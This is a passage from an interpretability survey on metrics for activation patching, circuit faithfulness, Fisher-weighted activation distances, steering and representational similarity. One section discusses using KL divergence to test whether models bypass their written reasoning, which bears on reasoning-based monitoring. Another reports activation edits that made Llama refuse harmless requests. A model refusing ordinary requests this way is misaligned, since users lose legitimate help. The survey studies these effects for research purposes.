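The prediction test is closely related to Kendall's tau. For each output, it fits a separate regression with no constant term and a single feature, the difference between two documents' scores. This regression can only predict that the second method orders all pairs the same way as the first, or all pairs the opposite way. Its accuracy is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2, so an accuracy of 0.75 means that tau is near either +0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the two methods must agree on some outputs and reverse each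 other's order on others. A method that needs less compute could then replace the other only if researchers knew in advance which outputs were reversed.

*XU-RS* (2026) combines several measures to check whether attributions for a Llama model stay stable when recalculated. It divides each multiple-choice prompt into six sections and requires a median Spearman's rho of at least 0.90 between section rankings. Swapping one pair of adjacent sections in a ranking gives 0.94, which is above that threshold, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89, which is just below it. It also requires an average overlap of at least 75% among the top 20 tokens, and a median difference of no more than two percentage points between the sections' shares of the total attribution. The last requirement uses the sizes of the scores, so it would detect a large shift in attribution between sections even if their order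 stayed the same.

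## Measuring the effect of an intervention inside a model

To find out which parts of a model produced an answer, researchers change the model's activations while it runs and measure how much the output changes. Their choice of measure can affect which parts they identify.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark they name.

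1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component.

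If patching one component makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Patching components that handle what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a place name should come next, has no effect.

Researchers can also copy Colosseum activations into the Eiffel Tower run to see which ones destroy the answer "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why restoring an answer and breaking it can give different results. If either of two heads can supply "Paris" alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking one doesn't change the answer because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one isn't enough.

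### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task. Much of the research on circuits uses a task in which the model must name a recipient. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task by hand, using 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

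A circuit's faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's performance. Researchers test it by ablating the rest of the model, for example by replacing those activations with averages or with values from another prompt.

### Five measures of an effect

Let *r* be the answer from the saved run ("Paris") and *r*′ the competing answer ("Rome"). Researchers can measure the effect of a patch as:

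- the change in the probability of *r*
- the change in its log-probability
- the change in the logit difference, logit(*r*) − logit(*r*′), often divided by the gap between the two unpatched runs so that 1 means full restoration
- the change in top-k accuracy, the share of prompts for which *r* is among the *k* most likely tokens
- the fall in the KL divergence from the saved run's output to the current output

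Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers. If the logit difference is *g*, the probability of "Paris" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Each patch in the table raises *g* by 2. The values in the KL column hold if *g* was 5 in the saved run.

| Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Rise in log-probability | Fall in KL (nats) | Top answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 1.98 | 1.97 | No |
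| −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.03 | No |

All three patches make the same change to the logits. Measured by probability, however, the patch that starts at −1 has about 30 times the effect of the one that starts at −6, while log-probability and KL rank the patch that starts at −6 highest.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider logits a more natural unit than probabilities because a transformer's components add their outputs to the residual stream. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but how much this changes the probability depends on the other components' outputs.

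The logit difference also doesn't capture some changes. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 60%, "John" 20%, and all other tokens 20% between them. A patch raises the logits of both names by 2. The logit difference stays at 1.10, but "Mary" rises to 73%, "John" rises to 24%, and the other tokens fall to 3%. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.21 nats. A researcher studying how the model chooses between the names would want to ignore this patch, but it could be the most important one to someone studying how the model predicts that a name comes next.

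### How the measure changed which components seemed important

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that the choice of measure can change published conclusions. Among other cases, they examined a 2022 proposal by Kevin Meng and colleagues that language models recall facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, using 145 pairs of prompts, then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

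Swapping the subject for another gave a ratio between the two positions' effects of 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference. Corrupting the subject with random noise instead gave ratios of 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of measure changed which position appeared to matter more.

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Wang's circuit includes two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), that make the correct name less likely. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant lowering the probability by at least 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so that metric missed the head, while logit difference and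 KL both detected it.

The next table gives the number of heads that each measure detected on three tasks when Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping words.

| Task | Logit difference | KL | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, first two names replaced | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Choosing a later year | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Completing Python documentation | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Logit difference and KL also detected every head that probability did, so the measures differed mostly on weaker effects. On the recipient task, KL missed both harmful heads, although it had found them when the researchers corrupted a different name. KL therefore doesn't reliably find harmful components either.

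### The case for each measure

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to calculate several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and to trust logit difference most when the measures conflict. They also recommend trying several corrupted prompts, because each one reveals only the components that respond to the change made in that prompt.

Logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve when a patch damages the model. Suppose it is −4 in the Colosseum run and +4 in the Eiffel Tower run. A patch that made every token equally likely would raise it to 0, which counts as restoring half the original performance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "Paris" would then have a probability of 0.00002. The log-probability of each answer would reveal the damage, and so would KL, which would rise from about 3.9 to 10.7 nats.

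Probability is the easiest measure to interpret because it is how often the model would give the answer. Log-probability doesn't require a competing answer, but it barely changes once the right answer is already likely, and it doesn't show whether a patch promoted that answer or suppressed others. Top-k accuracy hides partial effects and can attribute the entire effect to whichever component pushes the answer over the threshold. It is better suited to checking whether a finished circuit gets the answer right.

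*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) argues for using KL when software searches for circuits. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts with all of a model's connections and works backwards from the output. It replaces each connection's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if this raises the KL from the original model's output by less than a chosen threshold.

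KL doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it can be used for any next-token prediction task. It also prevents the search from finding a circuit that outperforms the model and therefore misdescribes it. When Conmy and colleagues maximised logit difference on the recipient task, some circuits scored more than 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Trying to match the model's score instead was unstable, with the circuit's logit difference swinging between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run. When it exceeded the model's, the search discarded components that it would otherwise have kept.

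They then tested how well ACDC ranked the connections in hand-found circuits above all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the recipient task, it scored 0.869 with KL and 0.589 with logit difference. On the later-year task, it scored 0.853 with KL and 0.461 with a difference in probabilities. On the documentation task, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.982 with KL and 0.972 without it. KL's advantage depends on the search method, as a gradient-based method did slightly better without KL on all three tasks. The rounding errors described earlier can also distort KL scores for the weakest connections.

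The two recommendations, both from papers Heimersheim co-wrote, are compatible. Logit difference is useful for finding the components that determine which of two particular answers the model favors, while KL is useful for testing whether a circuit reproduces everything the model predicts at that point.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Even with a fixed measure, a circuit's score depends on what replaces the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang's recipient circuit. Its original faithfulness score was 87%, meaning that its average logit difference was 87% of the full model's. Miller and colleagues varied three choices:

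- whether to ablate whole components or only individual connections
- whether to substitute average activations or activations from another prompt
- whether to treat the circuit as active at every token or only at the positions Wang's team had specified

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of connections at specific positions, but testing it in exactly that form gave a median score well above 100%.

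The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. With either method, a circuit whose logit differences are too high on some prompts and too low on others can score close to 100%. Averaging KL avoids this cancellation because KL is never negative.

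Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer built to carry out a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so substituting activations from another prompt leaves this information intact, while substituting zeros destroys it. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation.

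Conmy and colleagues searched for this circuit by replacing activations with those from other prompts, but compared the results with the circuit for replacing activations with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the matching circuit as the standard, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly. A search method can therefore score badly because the reference circuit was defined for a different intervention.

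### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers often compare two circuits by their overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits with high overlap can still differ in faithfulness. Suppose the answer must pass through three connections in a row, and a circuit of 100 connections that includes all three can do the task. Removing one of the three leaves a circuit that overlaps 99% with the original but no longer works.

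Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, but the words came from different frequency bands. The average overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.76 in the smallest. The overlap between circuits from the same band was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher.

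Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections found in only one band were specialised for that band. They added these connections to the ones found in every band and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band, depending on the model. Specialised connections should have helped much less on other bands, so this suggests that the search had mostly chosen between interchangeable routes.

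The shared connections also show that overlap is a poor guide to faithfulness. The connections found in every band recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the connections found in most bands raised the recovered accuracy to at least 99% in every model except the smallest.

The researchers checked that their tests could detect real specialisation by training small transformers to follow two rules using different components. The tests distinguished the circuits, but they did not cover specialisation at individual token positions or within a component.

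A looser circuit test would have hidden some of this. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, so they test a larger circuit than the one they found. In the Pythia models, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Different phrasings can also lead to different circuits. Wu and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and found almost no overlap between the circuits for two groups of sentence patterns. They conclude that no single circuit may cover a whole task. The Pythia results are a reason to want more evidence for this than low overlap. Wu and colleagues do give one example. An edit based on one sentence's circuit, meant to encourage plural verbs, encouraged singular verbs in another sentence.

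Circuits can get extreme faithfulness scores on individual prompts, which reached tens of thousands of percent in Miller's tests. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so it becomes unstable when the model's effect is close to zero. If changing the subject shifts the model's verb probabilities by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.021, faithfulness is 2,100%, although the two differ by only 0.02. In the experiments, the worst relative errors tended to occur on prompts where the model's effect was small, but the absolute errors on those prompts tended to be smaller than elsewhere. Reporting the absolute difference as well would show which extreme scores matter.

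### KL when the answer is nearly certain

Safety researchers hope to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, which only works if that reasoning influences the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested this by blocking attention so that the answer couldn't draw directly on the prompt. They then measured the KL divergence from the normal answer distribution to the new one. A large divergence suggests that the model was bypassing its written reasoning.

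KL divergence became unreliable in a model trained to repair computer code, whose answers were often nearly certain. It varied strongly, but not in a consistent direction, with the entropy (spread) of the model's normal answer distribution. It therefore partly measured the model's certainty instead of its use of a shortcut.

The same change in logits can produce different KL values depending on how certain the model was originally. Suppose there are two possible answers, and blocking the prompt always lowers the logit difference by 4. KL is 1.52 nats if the difference was originally 2, 0.60 if it was 4, and only 0.016 if it was 8. This explains some dependence on entropy, but not the uneven pattern in the experiment.

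A second KL measure, taken with access to the written reasoning blocked instead of access to the prompt, ranked two models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues gave the models science questions with misleading hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen's reasoning should have mattered more to its answers, but blocking it produced a smaller KL than blocking DeepSeek's.

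Gradient-based measures ranked the models correctly and varied more smoothly with entropy. They calculate what share of the answer's total sensitivity comes from the prompt's tokens and what share comes from the reasoning's tokens. When a model is nearly certain, the gradients tend to shrink together, so the shares can stay stable. The ranking test is weak evidence because, with only two models, any measure had an even chance of ordering them correctly. Mentioning a hint also differs from relying on the written reasoning, so the KL measure may have been wrong about the hints but right about how much each model needed its reasoning.

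## Activation distances weighted by their effect on the output

Euclidean distance treats every direction in activation space alike, so two changes to an activation can have the same length but very different effects on the model's predictions. Researchers can instead weight each direction by how strongly the output depends on it. The weighted distance still compares activations, but its scale comes from the KL divergence between the model's output distributions.

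### Errors of the same length

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Standard training keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original in Euclidean distance.

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether a small reconstruction error also had a small effect on a model's output. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. He called the reconstruction errors pathological because, depending on the layer, they caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence from the model's normal predictions as the random points did.

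Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a purely random error mostly points in directions where they hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim therefore tried errors that point along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same covariance. These errors generally produced a KL closer to that of the autoencoder's errors. At layer 6, the errors based on artificial activations almost matched it, though the agreement varied considerably between layers.

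By this standard, the autoencoder's errors are fairly ordinary in some layers, but they are far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length.

A large Euclidean error can also accompany a low output KL. Lee and Heimersheim note that this is generally the case for "end-to-end" sparse autoencoders, which are trained to keep the KL low. Ranking autoencoders by Euclidean error could therefore favor one that disturbs the model more.

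### Deriving the weighted distance

Suppose we add a small vector *v* to an activation, and this changes the logit of token *i* by δᵢ. If pᵢ is the token's original probability, the formula for computing KL from logits becomes

KL = ln Σᵢ pᵢe^δᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ.

When the changes are small, the first term is close to the average of δ plus half its variance. The second term subtracts the average, which leaves

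KL ≈ ½ [Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ)²] = ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ.

KL is therefore about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because the softmax output stays the same.

The last step is to express the logit changes in terms of *v*. The Jacobian J is a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that coordinate, so δ ≈ Jv and

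KL ≈ ½ vᵀGv, where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

Here J turns the change in the activation into changes in the logits, and diag(p) − ppᵀ, the Fisher information of the softmax, gives the variance of those changes. Jᵀ brings the result back into activation coordinates, which is why mathematicians call G a pullback metric. The length of *v* under G is √(vᵀGv), which can be zero even when *v* isn't.

This distance doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates that affected Euclidean and cosine distance in Cain's classifiers. Under Cain's matrix D, *v* becomes Dv and J becomes JD⁻¹. Their product is still Jv, so the distance is the same.

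For example, a model with two coordinates, x and y, might answer "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and "no" otherwise, regardless of y. The only nonzero entry in G is then p(1 − p), the weight on x. At x = 0 this weight is 0.25, so a step of 1 along x has a predicted KL of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.120. At x = 6 the probability of "yes" is 99.75%, and the same step has a predicted KL of only about 0.001. A step of any size along y has a KL of 0.

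### How uneven GPT-2's activation space is

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed G exactly at four layers of GPT-2 small, for 100 contexts per layer. If Euclidean distance were the right measure, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally. At every layer, even the closest such multiple differed from the typical G by more than 97% of G's size.

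That percentage is less informative than it looks, because a G that weighted half of the 768 directions equally and ignored the rest would already differ by 71%. The effective rank, computed from the entropy of G's eigenvalues, is easier to interpret because it equals *k* when *k* directions share all the weight equally.

| Layer | Median effective rank, out of 768 | Middle half of contexts |
|---|---|---|
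| 3 | 18 | 14–25 |
| 6 | 29 | 21–42 |
| 9 | 117 | 39–152 |
| 11 | 131 | 52–154 |

At layer 3, then, the next-token prediction depends mainly on at most a few dozen directions, and a random step lies almost entirely outside them. This may partly explain why random errors did so little damage in Gurnee's experiment.

The effective rank was only 3 to 6 out of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The approximation used to estimate it kept 50 directions, so the result could not have exceeded 50.

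### Choosing a steering direction

Wang and colleagues used G to look for steering vectors that change one concept while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. If *q* is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, the step with the lowest KL for a given change in score is proportional to G⁻¹q. Suppose two coordinates contribute equally to the score, but the first has 100 times the weight in G. The best step moves 100 times as far along the second coordinate as along the first. For the same change in score, its KL is about 1/25 that of a step that moves equally along both.

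They tested this on verb endings, such as changing "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They used each method to raise the probability of the new form to the same level, then compared the KL among all the other tokens. On GPT-2, the median ratio of an existing method's KL to FishBack's ranged from 1.4 to 6.5 across methods.

To isolate G's contribution, they replaced G with the identity matrix and changed nothing else. On GPT-2, this Euclidean version had a median of 1.30 times FishBack's KL. At early and middle layers, the ratio was 1.79 on Llama and 2.45 on Qwen, but the difference was not significant at the deepest layer tested in either model.

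A factor of 1.3 is modest for a space so far from Euclidean. The gain is probably small in part because the Euclidean version used the same *q*, which Wang and colleagues had computed with the Jacobian, so it already partly accounted for the output. The gain also depends on the concept. If *q* lies along a single eigenvector of G, then G⁻¹q points the same way as *q* and the correction has no effect.

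The comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the target, and one existing method, ActAdd, reached just 13% of its targets at layer 3. Verb endings are also much simpler than refusal or honesty, and the method has not been tested on either of those.

### Pulling back Hellinger distance

Other researchers start from the Hellinger distance between outputs,

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σᵢ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

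It is a true metric and never exceeds 1. For small changes its square is about a quarter of KL, so it gives the same G apart from a constant factor.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used it to study how Llama 3.1 8B handles ordered concepts. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the average output distributions and measured distances along it using Hellinger distance. The table shows how well two kinds of activation distance correlated with distance along the output curve.

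| Concept | Along the activation curve | Straight line between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Both curves pass through the same answers in the same order, so on each curve the distance between two answers grows with the number of answers between them. These distances would correlate strongly even if the curves' individual step lengths were unrelated, as long as the steps were fairly even.

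The steering results are more convincing. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line instead made probability jump between days that weren't adjacent, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day. The shortest path in Euclidean distance can pass through activations that the model never normally produces.

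Computing G at every point on a path takes a lot of compute. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an encoder to map activations into a space where Euclidean distance approximates the Hellinger distance between outputs. Steering with this encoder reached the intended answer on all four of these tasks. For weekdays and months, the outputs along the path stayed closer to natural ones than with the alternatives, but they did not for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. A learned substitute for G therefore needs to be checked on each task.

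A related method pulls distances in a hidden layer back to the network's inputs. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) used it to distinguish two kinds of small network that look almost identical under Procrustes.

### Flat regions with sharp edges

The most serious objection to G is that it describes only small changes. In the two-coordinate example, the formula fails badly for large steps from x = 6:

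| Change in x | Predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
| 6 to 0 | 0.044 | 0.68 |
| 6 to −6 | 0.18 | 5.97 |

The last step reverses the model's answer, but the formula gives it only a slightly higher KL than a step from 0 to 1.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took a language model's activations for two prompts after the first layer and moved gradually from one to the other. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in" instead of "very", the final layer's activation barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Researchers call the flat parts activation plateaus. Between prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was gradual. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training,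 and untrained models had none.

KL is a poor measure for finding plateaus. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, instead used the Euclidean distance between final-layer activations because plots of KL tended to obscure the plateaus. This may be because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its curve starts flat in any smooth network, even without a plateau.

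*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports such an edge along the refusal direction of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Activations from refusals and from compliant answers lay in separate regions. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. A safety researcher may care more about whether a change crosses this kind of edge than about how long the change is, and G computed at the starting point doesn't show where the edge is.

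One remedy is to divide the path into small steps, recompute G at each, and add up the lengths √(vᵀGv). From x = 6 to x = −6, the total is 2.94, close to the maximum of π for two possible answers. Using only the G at x = 6 gives 0.60. Finlayson and colleagues used a similar method with Euclidean distances at a later layer. They measured how much the intervening layers stretched each part of a path between two activations. Paths between natural activations usually crossed a strongly stretched barrier, while paths between artificial activations with similar statistics usually didn't. But the total depends on the path, and the weekday experiment shows that a straight line can be a poor choice.

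The direction given by G may also be more reliable than G's prediction of the KL. In small artificial models, Wang and colleagues compared FishBack's direction with the one that actually minimised KL. The median cosine between them was at least 0.997, even though the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range in which their theory guarantees the predicted KL. That range is a worst-case bound, and the two directions may agree less closely in real language models.

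Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether any formula of the form vᵀGv could describe the edge of a plateau. They measured how far they had to move an activation along directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of two such directions, before the later layers responded strongly. If such a formula holds, the edge is an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. The median exponent was 2.02 for random directions but 2.30 for concept directions. The results were similar in six models, and also when they measured the response by KL.

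With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two concept directions has to go about 5% further than either one alone, once each is scaled by its own distance to the edge. The concept directions used for this estimate are probably imprecise, which would pull the exponent towards 2. In a toy model with known concepts, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, which corresponds to going 12% to 15% further. An ellipse is therefore a reasonable approximation to the shape of the edge for two directions at a time. This ellipse may differ from the one G describes at the starting point, because G there reflects the flat region inside the edge.

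### Which inputs, which outputs and whose G

G differs between contexts. At layer 9 of GPT-2, G had an effective rank below 39 for a quarter of contexts and above 152 for another quarter. Averaging G over many contexts gives a single distance, but this average, like an average KL, can hide a direction that matters on only a few prompts. Researchers who care about harmful requests should therefore compute G on those requests.

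The formula also covers only the next token. A G computed for the first token of a response could give almost no weight to a change that begins several tokens later. Many of the refusals that Mistral-7B lost after cache quantization changed in this way. Researchers can use the chain rule to add up the KL over later tokens, but this takes more compute. Even then, G gives no weight to information that the model stores but doesn't currently use.

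Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy raises another problem, because each has its own Jacobian and so its own G. For example, the directions from Ward and colleagues induced backtracking only in the tuned model, so they could be short under the base model's G and long under the tuned model's. A paper should say which G it used.

Computing the full matrix G for a model with eight billion parameters would take thousands of passes through the later layers at every step. Wang and colleagues' approximation takes the equivalent of a few hundred, and their experiments on Llama used about a minute and a half of GPU time per case. Researchers don't need G to compare just two activations. They can patch one in place of the other and compute the exact KL, which takes one extra run and works even on plateaus. G is worth computing when they want to know which of many possible changes would affect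 the output, without testing each one.

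## When outputs and internals disagree about how much has changed

Researchers often measure only a model's outputs or only its activations, then draw unreliable conclusions about both. For example, they infer that an unlearned model has lost the knowledge because its answers look right, but the knowledge may still be there. They also infer that two fine-tuned models differ in some important way if a probe can tell them apart, which doesn't necessarily follow.

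### What identical outputs guarantee

A language model's logits are the dot products of its final activation for the text x, f(x), with its token vectors. Many image classifiers compute theirs in the same way, with labels in place of tokens. Suppose two such models, with the same number of dimensions, assign identical probabilities to every token for every text. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a theorem that an invertible matrix A must then connect their final activations:

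f(x) = A f′(x).

The theorem assumes a diversity condition, which requires both the activations and the differences between token vectors to vary in every dimension. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it should easily meet the requirement for token vectors.

You can convert a linear probe for one of these models into an equally accurate probe for the other. But A may stretch the space, as D did in Cain's classifiers, so cosine similarities and CKA can still differ. The theorem covers only the activations just before the logits, and earlier layers may differ in other ways.

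### Why a small KL guarantees much less

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and close outputs don't guarantee that their final activations are linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any KL divergence above zero, however small, there are two models whose outputs are at least that close but whose final activations are far from being linear maps of each other.

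Suppose a classifier has four labels and represents both images and labels as vectors in two dimensions. In model A, the label vectors have length ρ, and "cat" points north, "dog" east, "truck" south and "car" west. The model maps every image to a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as the correct label. Model B is identical, except that the "dog" and "truck" vectors have swapped directions, and so have the vectors for images of dogs and trucks.

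For a picture of a cat, model A's logits are ρ for "cat", 0 for "dog" and "car", and −ρ for "truck". Model B's logits are the same, but with "dog" and "truck" swapped. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on "cat", so the KL divergence between them shrinks even though the straight-line distance between their logits grows.

| ρ | KL (nats) | Distance between logits |
|---|---|---|
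| 3 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 0.00000004 | 28.3 |

The activations are the same at every ρ. Cats and trucks point in opposite directions in A but are at right angles in B. A linear map would keep them opposite, so no linear map turns A's activations into B's.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a larger version of this construction. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation (the average correlation that CCA finds) never exceeded 0.001. Two classifiers can also therefore come as close as you like to a perfect training loss and still arrange their inputs in unrelated ways.

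A similar rearrangement occurred in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions for their final activations. In one network, images of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in a retrained copy they lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55.

This shows that similar performance doesn't imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about what small divergences imply, because the KL between the two networks was about 1.1 nats. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces a choice about which classes are neighbours, and that choice may be less necessary in larger networks. In tests on artificial data, wider networks did learn more similar representations.

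### Distances that do limit the difference

KL misses the rearrangement because it weights each log-ratio by the token's probability. At ρ = 10, model A gives a picture of a cat a 0.00005 probability of being a dog and a 0.000000002 probability of being a truck. The ratio of these probabilities shows that A places cats nearer to dogs than to trucks, but neither probability affects KL much.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance from log-probabilities. They divide each label's log-probability by how much its log-odds against a reference label vary across inputs. They then measure how much the gap between the two models' values varies across inputs, and take the largest result for any label. A second term does the same with inputs and labels swapped, and two smaller terms make the distance a true metric. If this distance is ε and the activations have M dimensions, the dissimilarity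 between the representations is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1.

That guarantee is rarely useful in practice. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below 0.00012. Even with two dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.25, and the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was 1.55.

A simpler measure appears in a follow-up by much the same team, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They subtract each model's average logit, which softmax ignores anyway, and compare what remains:

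d² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²,

where u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of logits for input x. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where *m* is the number of dimensions and μ is the variance of the logits in the least variable of the *m* directions they occupy. In the four-label example, d² is 2ρ², *m* is 2 and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 at every ρ. Unlike a small KL, it never suggests that the two models are alike.

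KL also bounds the logit distance d, but only if no probability falls below some minimum τ. In that case, d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL. If τ is one in a million and the KL is 0.001, this upper bound on d² is still about 760,000. Replacing KL with JS doesn't remove the problem.

The logit distance also reverses the order of the two changes from the section on KL, at 3.1 for the swap of "big" and "large" and 9.2 for the dangerous token. But it gives every token equal weight, however improbable. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logit in a 50,000-token vocabulary gives a distance of about 22, although the KL is only 0.005. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that unlikely labels may carry noise, and they have not yet tested the measure on language models.

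They did test it in distillation, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 kinds of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The students copied only its outputs for the kinds of bird. They then used a linear probe to test whether the attributes could be read from each student's activations.

| Network | Accuracy on kind of bird | Accuracy on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
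|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would give 3%, so the KL student had lost nearly everything a linear probe could use, yet it named the birds slightly better than its teacher. The comparison is flawed, however, because the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher than the KL student did, even when measured in KL. Part of the difference may therefore come from incomplete training on KL rather than from what KL ignores.

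### Unlearning that looks complete

Unlearning tests can mislead in a related way, because a model can lose nearly all its accuracy on some material and still recover it after one short round of training. Xu and colleagues gave the language model Yi-6B a series of 100 unlearning requests, at several learning rates, in addition to the single request described earlier. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on the material it was meant to forget.

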